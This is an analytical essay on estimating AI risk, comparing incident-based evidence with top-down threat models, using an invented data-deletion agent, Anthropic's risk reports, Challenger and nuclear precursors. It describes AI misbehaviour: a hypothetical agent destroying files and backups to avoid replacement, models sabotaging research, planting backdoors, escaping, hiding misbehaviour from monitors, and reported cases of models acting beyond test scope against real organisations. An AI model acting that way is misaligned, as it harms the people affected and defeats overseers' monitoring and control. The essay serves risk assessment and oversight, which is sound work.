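In a paper from February 2026, Srivastava and Sah put the same idea into a general formula for automated systems:

**expected loss = P(F) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H]**

P(F) is the probability that the AI fails. P(H | F, A) is the probability that a failure spreads into harm, given the level of automation *A*. E[S | H] is the average size of the loss once harm occurs. Srivastava and Sah score who makes the decision, how hard it is to override and how slowly people detect a failure. They set *A*, which runs from 0 to 1, to the highest of the three scores, because one weak point can be enough to let a failure spread into harm.

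In the deletion example, P(F) is 6 in 100,000 sessions. With independent safeguards, the chance of spreading is 0.05 × 0.02 × 0.1, or 1 in 10,000. Over 2,000,000 sessions, the product of these two probabilities again gives 0.012 losses. With dependent safeguards, the chance of spreading is 1 in 1,000.

Srivastava and Sah argue that companies spend too much on making models fail less often and too little on stopping failures from spreading. They illustrate this with an imaginary lender whose AI handles 1,000 loan applications a month and gets 3% of them wrong, with each harmful error costing $50,000. At the same error rate, the lender loses $1,275,000 a month if 85% of the errors go through, but $225,000 if human reviewers catch 85% of them.

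The split is helpful, but the formula assumes that the failure rate doesn't depend on the level of automation. This seems doubtful for agents. A developer that gives its agents more freedom will probably also give them longer and harder tasks, and they may fail more often as a result. Srivastava and Sah concede that the assumption doesn't always hold, and note that an agent's mistakes can build up over several steps before anyone detects them, which makes harm both more likely and more severe.

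The calculation for Srivastava and Sah's one real case is unconvincing. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost $440 million in 45 minutes because of a software error. They divide this by an assumed maximum loss of $500 million and an automation score of 0.9, and infer that the deployment had a 98% chance of failing. You can't infer how likely a loss was from its size. The same arithmetic would give a failure probability of zero for a firm that had lost nothing through luck.

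They leave testing the theory to future work. It would require companies to log failures that someone caught before they took effect, since otherwise nobody can tell a model that rarely fails from one whose failures are usually caught. Incident records would also need to include the level of automation at the time, which most currently don't.

### Which AI harms give warning

Precursor analysis suits harms that need several things to go wrong one after another, if the early steps are common and leave traces. Data loss is a good example. An agent breaking into another company's network may be another, because it typically has to find an open connection, get a password and then use it. Many attempts will stop partway, and the logs should show how far each one got.

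Other harms have fewer steps that a developer can see. If a chatbot gives someone working instructions for a weapon, any later steps towards harm happen outside the developer's systems. The developer could treat partial or unsuccessful answers as precursors, but would have to guess what the user could have done with a complete answer.

Behaviour that appears only in rare conditions may give no warning. Suppose an agent would destroy files and their backups if it learned that another model was about to replace it, and that this happens once in 10 million sessions. At 2,000,000 sessions a quarter, the developer would wait more than a year on average for the first case. The 120 ordinary deletions wouldn't help estimate this risk because they have a different cause, carelessness, just as roof falls in mines gave little warning of truck accidents. Developers can stage such situations in tests,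 but only the ones they think of.

Concealment causes a different problem, because the precursors exist but nobody sees them. METR judged that routine monitoring could have caught every case in its catalogue, but a catalogue of discovered cases can't include those that agents successfully hid.

New abilities can also make old precursors misleading. If today's agents never get past the second step of a break-in because they lack the skill for the third, that lack of skill is acting as a safeguard. A new version could remove it, but the old version's logs would still put the probability of getting past the second step, once an agent has reached it, near zero. The developer should therefore mark every step that failed only for lack of ability, and test the new version on those steps before relying on the old figures.

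## When frontline evidence and top-down risk assessments disagree

An event tree filled in with real deletions gives a bottom-up estimate, meaning one built from observed events. Most published assessments of catastrophic risk from AI are top-down. Their writers start from a threat model, a step-by-step description of how a serious harm could happen, and judge each step from tests, general evidence and experience. The two kinds of estimate can differ by a factor of ten or more for the same AI model, and the developer then has to work out why.

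### Attempting harm and succeeding

Anthropic's first top-down assessment took six months. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) describes gathering information from hundreds of people for a 60-page report on Claude Opus 4. The report set out nine representative pathways to catastrophe. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) left out most of the evidence from after the model's release, so that the same analysis could cover later models with similar abilities. It covered Opus 4.1 but not Sonnet 4.5 or Haiku 4.5. The drawback of leaving out this evidence is that little of what users noticed about Opus 4 could affect the result.

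The threat model in Anthropic's 2026 assessments is a model that has wide access inside an organisation and uses it to tamper with systems or decisions, which makes a later catastrophe more likely. In its April update on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic considered six ways this could happen. The model could do deliberately poor safety research, sabotage particular research projects, hide backdoors in code, poison the data used to train later models, escape onto outside computers, or keep running inside the company without permission. Anthropic then split the risk into two factors:

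**risk = chance that the model attempts the harm × chance that the attempt succeeds**

Anthropic assessed the first factor using alignment tests (which check whether a model acts as its developer intends), checks of the training data, pilot use by staff and experience with earlier models. It assessed the second by looking at how much its monitors and security controls cover and how well they work. It combined the two into a rating of "very low, but higher than for previous models".

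The split is useful because different evidence bears on each factor, and different teams can improve them. But the factors are not independent. Anthropic used its tests of the model's ability to act covertly to estimate both, so if those tests are misleading, both estimates will be too low. If a company puts each factor at 1%, multiplying them gives a risk of 1 in 10,000. But if the kind of model that would attempt sabotage is also good at hiding it, so that 20% of attempts succeed, the risk is 1 in 500.

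A threat model can also leave a factor out of the final multiplication. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* praises the April update for discussing how misaligned behaviour could spread across a model's deployment, but notes that none of the later sections on overall risk mention this spread.

### Known and unknown misalignment

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) uses a finer split. It covers Mythos 5 and a stronger internal model called Model 2. It adds two pathways, in which a model undermines research at another AI developer or decisions in a major government. Anthropic had left these pathways out in April because Mythos Preview was not on general release.

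The report divides misalignment by whether Anthropic has reason to think it exists, and by how widely it would show. *Pervasive* misalignment appears across a broad range of inputs, so it should turn up in training or testing. *Context-dependent* misalignment appears only under conditions narrow enough for tests to miss. The risk from the eight pathways is then the sum of three parts: known misalignment, unknown pervasive misalignment and unknown context-dependent misalignment. Each part has the same three factors:

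**probability that it occurs × expected harm if it does × share of the harm not mitigated**

| Type of misalignment | Anthropic's claim about probability or harm | Anthropic's claim about mitigation | What frontline reports could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Expected harm is low | Likely to be mitigated | How often it happens and how badly it ends |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely to be mitigated | A lack of reports is fairly good evidence against it |
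| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Expected harm is low, with less confidence | Likely to be mitigated | A lack of reports is weak evidence against it |

The last column is an inference from the definitions. To complete its case, Anthropic also claims that its eight pathways are a sufficient list and that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low.

Most of this depends on one other claim, that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to undermine oversight without leaving evidence. According to *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary by Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI closely, Anthropic accepts that if this claim is wrong, many of the others fail too. The nine cells of a table like this one can therefore look like separate safeguards when several would fail together, as backups and monitoring did in the example of deleted data.

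The argument about mitigation shows how this could happen. As Mowshowitz summarises it, to succeed, a model would have to plan or try so often that Anthropic would catch it at least once. If ten attempts each had an independent 30% chance of detection, all ten would escape notice only about 3% of the time. But if the model acted only where it was unmonitored, every attempt would escape notice, however many it made.

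Mowshowitz agrees that the formula is true, because every risk must fall into one of its categories, but doubts that anybody can measure the terms. He also objects that Anthropic wrote the list of pathways and then explained why each one was under control, so the list is not a fair sample of what might go wrong. The pathways would be better evidence if someone else had chosen them after Anthropic had designed its safeguards.

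### Engineers and managers at NASA

Top-down estimates can become very inaccurate if nobody checks them against events. In January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch, killing all seven people on board. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated, asked people at NASA how likely they were to lose a shuttle on any given flight. Working engineers put the chance at roughly 1 in 100, and managers at 1 in 100,000. In *Personal Observations on the Reliability of the Shuttle* (1986), Feynman pointed out that the managers' figure meant NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

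The engineers' figure was much closer to the record of other rockets. Of nearly 2,900 earlier flights, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for mature designs, and that special care might bring the rate a little below 1 in 100. NASA officials replied that people took far more care over a crewed vehicle, so the record of uncrewed rockets did not apply. That is a reasonable objection to old data in general, but here the extra care would have to account for a thousandfold improvement, and Feynman found no sign of one in how NASA built and inspected the parts.

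Challenger was lost on the shuttle programme's 25th flight. The 24 safe flights before it could not have settled the disagreement, because a shuttle with a 1 in 100 chance of disaster per flight gets through 24 flights 79% of the time. The chance of at least one loss in 25 flights is 22% if the engineers were right and 0.025% if the managers were, so the loss was about 900 times as likely under the engineers' figure. Someone who had been 99% sure of the managers' figure should then have been 90% sure of the engineers'. NASA eventually flew 135 shuttle missions and lost two, or about 1 in 68.

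The managers also had warnings before the accident. On earlier flights, hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the booster rockets, but the shuttles had come back safely, and the managers took this as proof of a safety margin. Feynman argued that the designers had never meant the seals to erode, so the erosion showed that the managers did not fully understand the rocket.

### Two estimates for nuclear reactors

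The NRC's precursor programme led to a similar dispute, with a less clear outcome. The government's 1975 *Reactor Safety Study* had estimated the chance of a core meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 for each year a reactor runs. Its analysts built event trees for two plants and applied the results to the whole industry. In 1978, the panel that urged the NRC to use more operating data also concluded that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty.

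In 1982 Joseph Minarick and Christopher Kukielka published the first precursor study, *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents*. They screened about 19,400 reports from 1969 to 1979 and identified 169 precursors. From these they estimated 1.7 to 4.5 cases of severe core damage per 1,000 reactor-years, 34 to 90 times the 1975 figure. Three events accounted for most of the estimate: the accident at Three Mile Island, a fire at the Browns Ferry plant and a loss of instruments at Rancho Seco.

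The nuclear industry replied that the new figure was far too high. Its reviewers argued that the study gave operators too little credit for recovering from failures, and so overestimated one factor in the calculation, the chance that the remaining safeguards would fail. They also argued that plants had since fixed many of the weaknesses, which raises the question of whether the old data still described them.

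Later experience supports part of each side's case. American reactors had run for only a little over 400 reactor-years by the end of 1979, so Three Mile Island alone gives a rate of about 2.3 accidents per 1,000 reactor-years, which is within the precursor study's range. One accident is little to go on, but if the true rate were 1 in 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of any accident in that period would have been about 2%. Since then American commercial reactors have run for more than 4,000 reactor-years without another case of core damage, while the lower end of the precursor study's range implies about seven.

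Minarick and Kukielka's estimate may therefore have been roughly right for the 1970s, but it would have been a poor forecast for the decades that followed. The precursors were still useful because they revealed weaknesses that the 1975 study had underrated, though fixing those weaknesses would have made the estimate out of date. A developer that patches its agents after every incident should expect its own estimates to go out of date in the same way.

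### Dangers that leave no reports

Both of those cases involved failures that had already begun to appear, which makes observed events look like the safer guide. A top-down estimate is needed most for dangers that are too rare, too well hidden or too new to have produced a report.

For rare dangers, a lack of reports often means only that the AI has not been used enough for them to appear. Testing may miss them too. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* points out that current methods search for inputs that make a model behave catastrophically, and that there may be too many possible inputs to search thoroughly. Risk assessors can still include such an event in a threat model and ask what would prevent it.

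Hidden dangers are harder to assess because the model itself affects what people see. In its April update, Anthropic describes a hypothetical model that decides it cannot risk getting caught, and so does nothing suspicious for months after release. The lack of bad behaviour would then not be good evidence of alignment. Anthropic thought this strategy very unlikely in models no more capable than Claude Opus 4.6, reasoning that it would probably have failed at some point and left signs.

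Evidence from older models is less reliable for new ones. Anthropic argues that if its earlier models had been pursuing dangerous goals, it would have expected warning signs after release, and it has seen none. It gave this argument less weight for Mythos Preview because the jump in ability from Opus 4.6 was larger than those between earlier releases. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* concludes that even the smaller changes between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 may have been large enough that the older model's good behaviour offers no strong assurance about the newer one.

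These are good reasons to keep a top-down estimate, but they can also protect it from any evidence. If even a year with few reported incidents counts as support for the threat model, because a clever model would avoid being caught, then no record could count against it. METR makes a similar complaint. It found few falsifiable predictions about the long tasks Opus 4.6 could complete, and Anthropic had not specified how often, or in what way, a model would have to misbehave before Anthropic would treat it as evidence against its claims.

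Developers can avoid the problem by writing down what they expect to see before release. For example, a prediction of "fewer than 20 unauthorised deletions a quarter" makes a team's threat model testable, at least for deletions. For a danger that nobody expects to observe, the team could predict the results of staged tests, or how many planted cases its monitors will catch.

### From "very low" to "low"

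Anthropic's ratings in 2026 show what happens when incidents meet an existing top-down argument.

| Month | Main models | Rating of risk from sabotage or misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| February | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| August | Claude Mythos 5 and Model 2 | Low |
| September | Claude Mythos 5.1 | Low |
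| November | Claude Mythos 5.2 | Low |

Between April and August, Anthropic disclosed that its models had got into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, then reported a separate incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took actions beyond the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs, and that these actions affected real people and organisations. That is 21% of runs, with a 95% interval of roughly 10% to 36%.

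Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, published in September, attributes the higher rating to greater uncertainty after the incident disclosures. Mowshowitz quotes the August report's statement that its arguments "likely still support" a rating of "very low". So Anthropic raised the rating without withdrawing the arguments for the old one.

A careful risk estimate should include the chance that the argument behind it is wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that an argument puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 10,000, but there is a 1% chance that the argument has a serious flaw and the risk is really 1 in 100. The total risk is then about 2 in 10,000, and about half of it comes from the possible flaw. If an incident raises the chance of a flaw from 1% to 10%, the total rises more than fivefold, to about 11 in 10,000, even though the argument itself hasn't changed.

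It also helps to ask which factor the incidents affect. Anthropic blamed its own incidents and AISI's on a failure of operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Its system cards had already described both alignment problems, so in the August formula the probability of misalignment was high before anyone heard of the incidents. The incidents mainly added information about the other two factors, by showing that the misalignment had affected real organisations and that a test environment that should have been sealed was open for months before anyone noticed.

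There is a fair case that this should not change the rating much. In all of these tests, the models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that released models normally have. In the incidents Anthropic found, the models had also been told they were in a simulation. A break-in during a hacking exercise is very different from the quiet sabotage of safety research, and none of the incidents followed any of the eight pathways to a catastrophe. Evidence about one kind of harm may be a poor guide to another, as with roof falls and truck accidents in mines.

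Mowshowitz thinks the old overall rating of "very low" was untenable anyway, because Anthropic rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as "low", and a total can't be lower than one of its parts. He is right if "low" means the same thing in both ratings. But as he also notes, Anthropic doesn't define the words precisely, so it is hard to show that any of these ratings is wrong. He is inclined to call the risk "medium". He also asks how Anthropic can be confident of noticing a misaligned model when it overlooked the break-ins until a disclosure by OpenAI prompted it to check. This objection concerns the mitigation factor, which the incidents weakened most.

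The August report also disclosed that contractor chats ran for months without bioweapon filters, which concerns the same factor in a different threat model. According to The Next Web, Anthropic also downgraded the safety verdict it had given itself in February. If a threat model assumes a safeguard works at its designed strength, its estimate will be wrong by a large factor wherever the safeguard isn't running, even if everything else in it was judged carefully.

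Later assessments started from the August one. When Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) on September 9, it had not yet assessed the transcripts of AISI's tests, and it did not publish that assessment until late October. In November, Help Net Security reported a rating of "low" for Mythos 5.2. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, calls that part of the model's system card an update "as a delta", meaning it covers what had changed since the last assessment. This saves work, but any mistake in the earlier factors carries over unless somebody rechecks them.

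Outside reviewers can't always make that check. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, was based only on the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Reviewers who see only a report can test whether its argument is coherent, but not whether the monitors caught what the argument assumes they caught.

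### Comparing the estimates factor by factor

Two totals that disagree give little idea of what to investigate. A developer can learn more by lining up the factors behind them.

1. *Check that both estimates cover the same thing.* They should refer to the same harm, model version, period and set of users. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from February included innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations in its threat model, while the April update excluded "honest mistakes". A careless deletion with terrible consequences could therefore count towards one estimate and not the other.
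2. *Write both as a product of the same factors.* If one estimate has no figure for a factor, its author should supply one, even as a range.
3. *Divide factor by factor.* The ratios multiply to give the ratio between the totals, so the largest ratio shows where most of the disagreement lies.
4. *Record where each figure came from.* If both teams took a figure from the same old audit, their agreement on it is not independent confirmation.
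5. *Look for evidence that would separate the two figures.* This usually costs much less than settling the whole argument.
6. *Replace the figure that fails, then recheck the others.* An assumption that was wrong in one place may have been used elsewhere.

Suppose the invented developer's safety team wrote a threat model for data loss before it had good reports, and assumed ten unauthorised deletions a quarter. The frontline evidence, which combines staff reports and monitor flags, implies 120 a quarter.

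| Factor | Threat model | Frontline evidence | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised deletions per quarter | 10 | 120 | 12 |
| Share with no backup | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1 |
| Share of those on a critical system | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1 |
| Share of those that nobody notices in time | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| **Unrecoverable losses per quarter** | **0.001** | **0.012** | **12** |

The number of deletions explains the whole gap, so the two teams only need to settle how often the agents delete things, not whether they are dangerous in general. Perhaps the safety team mistook an early count of about ten staff reports for the number of deletions, forgetting that staff report only about a fifth of deletions. If so, any other threat model that used raw report counts needs correcting too.

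More than one input can be wrong. If an audit shows that 20% of the deletions without a backup hit critical systems, instead of 2%, the frontline estimate rises to 0.12 losses a quarter, which is 120 times the threat model's figure. The number of deletions accounts for a factor of 12, and the share that hit critical systems accounts for a factor of ten. Retraining the agents would address only the number of deletions.

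The comparison is worth making even when the totals agree. A threat model with ten deletions, 60% of them without a backup, would also give 0.012 losses a quarter, but only because two errors, each by a factor of 12, cancel out. The developer would discover the errors when it doubled its backups and the risk didn't fall as expected.

Some risks have no frontline estimate. For example, reports of ordinary deletions can't be used to estimate the risk that the agent would destroy files and their backups if it were about to be replaced, because ordinary deletions have a different cause. The developer should list such a risk separately and add it to the total. Replacing the whole threat model with the bottom-up figure of 0.012 would set that risk to zero without any evidence.

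### Why the average is wrong

Splitting the difference between two teams' estimates can produce a number that the evidence already rules out. The midpoint between 10 and 120 deletions is 65, but the developer has already confirmed 96 separate deletions in its logs.

The average would be a poor answer even without the logs. Suppose the safety team was fairly confident in its estimate of 10, with a standard deviation of 5. A result of 120 is then 22 standard deviations away, so the team gave it almost no chance. A surprise that large suggests that the threat model had a mistaken assumption, and that its figure deserves little weight until somebody finds the mistake.

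A more sophisticated average doesn't solve this. The standard way to combine two normally distributed estimates weights each by one over its variance. With 10 ± 5 from the threat model and 120 ± 12 from the reports, the calculation is:

**(10 ÷ 25 + 120 ÷ 144) ÷ (1 ÷ 25 + 1 ÷ 144) = 26**

The combined estimate is 26 deletions, with a standard deviation of about 4.6, smaller than that of either original estimate. The safety team would have considered 26 deletions very unlikely, and the frontline evidence rules that number out. The formula assumes that both stated uncertainties are accurate, but in this case at least one is wrong.

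A better prior would include a small chance that the threat model is wrong. The team could have put 95% on its threat model and 5% on the model being badly wrong, in which case any number up to 1,000 was equally likely. Once the team saw evidence for 120, nearly all the probability would move to the second possibility, even though it started at only 5%, and the estimate would stay close to 120.

Combining estimates is sensible when they overlap. If the threat model had given 100 ± 30, the weighted average would be about 117, and both teams could accept it. But the ± 12 on the frontline figure covers only random variation. If staff and the monitor tend to notice the same obvious deletions, the true number could be as high as 216, and a prior that extends that far would be useful.

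### What a lack of reports is worth

Often, the threat model instead describes a serious danger, but nobody has reported anything like it, and people start to suspect that the threat model is too pessimistic. In its review of the Opus 4.6 report, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was "very low but not negligible", but said it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not been in public use for weeks without major incidents.

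METR had found significant problems with the reasoning behind that rating. The main evidence on how much Opus 4.6 could do by itself was a small survey of Anthropic's staff, and METR doubted that this would reliably catch worrying new abilities. It was also uncertain about the claim that the model could not hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests, partly because models can often recognise a test as artificial. The quiet weeks therefore made up for some weaknesses elsewhere. How much they should count for can be calculated with Bayes' rule:

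**odds of high risk afterwards = odds beforehand × (chance of no report if risk is high ÷ chance of no report if risk is low)**

Suppose the invented developer starts with a 10% chance that its agents pose a high risk of destroying data beyond recovery. If the risk is low, there is a 5% chance that somebody will send in a worrying report this quarter anyway. If the risk is high, and the developer has good monitors and willing staff, the chance of a report is 75%. After a quarter with no report, the probability of high risk is:

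**(0.10 × 0.25) ÷ (0.10 × 0.25 + 0.90 × 0.95) = 2.8%**

If monitors are poor and staff are reluctant to report, the chance of a report might be only 20% even when the risk is high. The probability of a quarter with no reports, given high risk, is then 0.80 instead of 0.25, and such a quarter lowers the probability of high risk only to 8.6%.

| Chance of a report if risk is high | Probability of high risk after no report | Probability of high risk after a report |
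|---|---|---|
| 75% | 2.8% | 63% |
| 20% | 8.6% | 31% |
| 5% | 10% | 10% |

In the last row, a report is equally likely whether the risk is high or low, so neither a report nor its absence changes the odds of high risk. In other cases, one report can outweigh a quarter without any. In the first row, a quarter without a report divides the odds of high risk by about four, while a report multiplies them by 15.

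Repeating the calculation each quarter can understate the risk, because a monitor with a blind spot has the same blind spot every quarter. If the 75% were certain and the quarters independent, four quarters without a report would reduce the 10% to about 0.05%. If there is instead an even chance that the true figure is 20% for the whole year, the probability of high risk after those four quarters is 2.7%, about 50 times higher. The longer nothing is reported, the more the remaining risk depends on the chance that the reporting system doesn't work.

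METR's remark turned out to have a weakness of this kind. METR reviewed the report in February and March 2026. In January, an early version of Opus 4.6 had got into a real organisation's systems during a cybersecurity test, but Anthropic didn't discover this until August. METR's statement was still accurate because it referred to public use, and the incident alone would probably not have changed METR's view of catastrophic risk. But a serious event involving this model went unnoticed for seven months at a company with more monitoring than most of its customers have. Someone who had assumed a 75% chance of hearing about trouble should have used a lower figure.

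The calculation so far also assumes that every kind of high risk is equally easy to notice. Suppose the developer's initial 10% consists of 8% for dangerously careless agents and 2% for agents that misbehave only when nobody can tell. Careless agents produce a report 75% of the time, while agents that hide their misbehaviour produce one 5% of the time, no more often than safe agents.

| | Before | After a quarter with no report |
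|---|---|---|
| Careless | 8% | 2.2% |
| Hiding | 2% | 2.1% |
| Low risk | 90% | 95.6% |

The quiet quarter lowered the total chance of high risk from 10% to about 4.4%. But hidden misbehaviour now makes up almost half of that risk, up from a fifth, and more quiet quarters would raise its share further. To reduce this part of the risk, the developer needs evidence that doesn't depend on somebody noticing a problem in ordinary use, such as staged situations where an agent could misbehave unseen, or checks of a model's internal workings. If the developer cut back on these tests because nobody had complained, it would be giving up the only evidence that bears on almost half of the remaining risk.

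## Reaching, recording and testing the organisation's risk judgement

Comparing two estimates factor by factor shows a developer which figures to check, but somebody still has to combine the figures into one rating and decide whether to launch. Some figures come from counts, such as the hypothetical developer's 120 unauthorised deletions a quarter. Others rely on judgement because the event has never happened, and how a group makes these judgements affects their accuracy.

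### Asking people before they talk to each other

Suppose the developer wants to estimate the chance that, within a year, an agent about to be replaced will destroy a critical system's files and backups. In an ordinary meeting, the head of product might open by saying it must be under 1%. Someone who thought it was 20% would then have to contradict a senior colleague, and might stay quiet.

Structured expert judgement is a family of methods designed to prevent this. A common version has five steps:

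1. A facilitator writes a question that people can read in only one way, stating the harm, the period and the amount of use.
2. Each person answers alone, with a best estimate and a range.
3. The facilitator shows everyone the answers without names, and the group discusses why they differ.
4. Each person revises their answer in private.
5. The facilitator combines the answers by a rule chosen in advance.

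Suppose five people answer 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2% and 20%. The median is 1% and the average is 4.7%, so anyone who chose between them after seeing the answers could choose the result. In the discussion, the person who said 20% explains that some agents' passwords also open the backup servers, which the others didn't know. The group then revises its answers to 2%, 3%, 4%, 5% and 15%, which average 5.8%. If the person who said 20% had misread the question, correcting the mistake would have lowered the average.

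The best-known method of this kind is Delphi, which researchers at RAND developed in the 1950s. Rowe and Wright's *Expert Opinions in Forecasting* (2001) reviews experiments on it. Delphi groups were more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in five studies, less accurate in one and about equal in two. The results favour Delphi, but the studies are few, and many of the experiments used students answering general-knowledge questions.

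Some methods also give some people's answers more weight than others'. In Roger Cooke's "classical model", experts respond to test questions whose answers the facilitator knows or will soon learn. An expert's answers count for more if the truth falls inside their ranges about as often as the expert said it would, and if those ranges are narrow. Colson and Cooke (2017) compared this weighting with equal weighting in 33 professional studies, using test questions that had not been used to set the weights. Cooke's weighting scored better overall in 26 of them because its answers were more precise, although equal weighting was better at capturing the truth.

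The hypothetical developer could ask how many of last quarter's confirmed deletions had no backup, and check the answers against its logs. But someone who estimates careless deletions well may be no better than others at estimating deliberate ones.

A staff survey skips most of these steps. Anthropic's February conclusion that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of automating research rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). Each answer was 6% of the total, and METR found in its original review that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also criticised the survey's framing and coarse answer options. It accepted the "very low" rating, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests.

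### Adding up the invented developer's risk

The developer now has two ways in which it could lose data for good. Ordinary careless deletions cause 0.012 unrecoverable losses a quarter if critical systems are backed up as often as others, or 0.12 if they usually aren't. Over a year, the chance of at least one loss is:

**1 − e^(−4 × 0.012) = 4.7%, or 1 − e^(−4 × 0.12) = 38%**

The team hasn't finished checking the backups and thinks the better case is 70% likely. That gives 0.7 × 4.7% + 0.3 × 38%, or about 15%. Adding the 5.8% for deliberate destruction brings the total to about 20% if the two risks are independent. If they aren't, the total is still between 15% and 21%.

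The developer should show both cases beside the total. The total would be about 10% if the backups turn out to be fine and about 42% if they don't, so finishing checking the backups would change the rating more than another meeting about the agents' motives would.

### What "very low" means to different readers

Readers disagree about whether a 20% chance is "low". In 1951 an American intelligence report called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped produce the report, later asked the colleagues who had agreed on those words what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

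Words for small risks cause similar trouble. European drug regulators use "rare" for side effects that affect between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 people. Knapp, Raynor and Berry (2004) told patients that a drug had a rare side effect, and on average the patients put their own chance of getting it at 18%. Patients who saw the figure instead guessed 2.1%, still much too high.

Defining probability words somewhere in the document is of limited help. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change publishes a scale on which "very unlikely" means a probability of less than 10%. Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014) tested the panel's statements on people in 24 countries, who read them as closer to 50% than the panel intended. Printing the numerical range next to the words brought readers closer to the intended meaning.

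A number must also be given with the period and exposure it covers. This table covers only careless deletions in the better case, and it assumes that customers' sessions carry the same risk as internal ones.

| What the rating covers | Expected losses | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter of internal use, 2 million sessions | 0.012 | 1.2% |
| One year of internal use, 8 million sessions | 0.048 | 4.7% |
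| 40 million customer sessions | 0.24 | 21% |

The agent is equally dangerous in every row, but a manager could honestly call the first row "very low" and a customer relations team be alarmed by the last.

The developer might therefore write: "We estimate a 20% chance (10% to 42%) of permanently losing a critical internal system's data in the next 12 months, over 8 million agent sessions." If risk report writers object that numbers like these look more exact than they are, they can publish a wider range. For catastrophes, where nobody can really defend 0.01% against 0.1%, the range can include both. "Very low" is just as uncertain, and each reader has to guess what range it means.

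### When the people who decide want to launch

The people who combine the estimates often have a reason to want a launch to go ahead. On the night before the space shuttle Challenger's last flight, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made its boosters, advised NASA on a call not to launch in the cold. NASA managers objected. During a break in the call, a Thiokol executive told the head of engineering to "take off your engineering hat and put on your management hat", and the company then withdrew its advice.

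Pressure rarely has to be that open to change an estimate. If a manager is a little optimistic about each of five uncertain factors and lowers each by a third, no single change would look dishonest, but the product would fall to about an eighth of what it was.

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), company experts draft each risk report and collect internal criticism. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead with a model. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps to choose the board, learn of these decisions afterwards. They have to approve the report only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on comparison with the risks other developers create.

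One remedy is an analyst who doesn't answer to the product team, can read the logs directly and gets no bonus when the product launches. This analyst can still miss things the product team knows but doesn't mention, and probably owns shares in the company.

The developer could also record dissent by keeping everyone's final estimate, with a sentence of reasons, before the rating goes to the executives. This takes almost no effort and lets the company find out later who was right. But in a small group everybody can guess who wrote what, so some people will soften their figures. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's August decision to raise its misalignment rating was "genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides. If the company did not record their estimates, nobody will be able to score them for accuracy.

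The strongest remedy is probably to fix the triggers for a review in advance, so that nobody needs the courage to ask for one. The invented developer could decide to delay a launch until a new review is done if any critical data are permanently lost, if the estimate exceeds 200 deletions a quarter, or if the monitor catches fewer than 60% of planted cases.

Companies can rewrite triggers, though. One of Anthropic's used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people develop novel biological weapons. In May 2026 Anthropic narrowed it to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. In its August risk report, Anthropic said that its models may give significant help but don't meet the new threshold. Anthropic said it made the change to track the danger more closely, which may be true. Mowshowitz accepts that rules sometimes need loosening, but wants a much higher bar for loosening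 a rule that a model is about to cross. He now expects AI companies to change or ignore any threshold that a model crosses in a way that seems harmless.

A trigger is also of little use if people can dispute whether it has been met. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. A count of deletions is harder to dispute than a judgement about how much AI speeds up research.

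### What Anthropic's checks could catch

Anthropic has more published checks on its risk reports than the invented developer would need for data loss. The table's last two columns are inferences from how each check works.

| Check | What it could catch | What it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| At least 200 employees get the unredacted report | False statements about their own work, and misleading redactions | A problem that nobody at the company has noticed |
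| Staff can report rule-breaking anonymously | A skipped step, or pressure to skip one | Bad judgement that breaks no rule |
| A Claude model compares the draft with internal records | Omissions, and claims that the records contradict | Anything that nobody wrote down |
| Outside experts review the report | Weak arguments and overconfidence | Facts that the company withholds or doesn't know |
| A third party checks procedure about once a year | Missing approvals and late reports | A wrong rating reached by the right procedure |

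Sharing the report with 200 people is useful because some of them will know, for example, that a particular monitor was off in March. But they also have to be willing to say so, and they have the same worries about colleagues and launches as anyone else who reports a problem.

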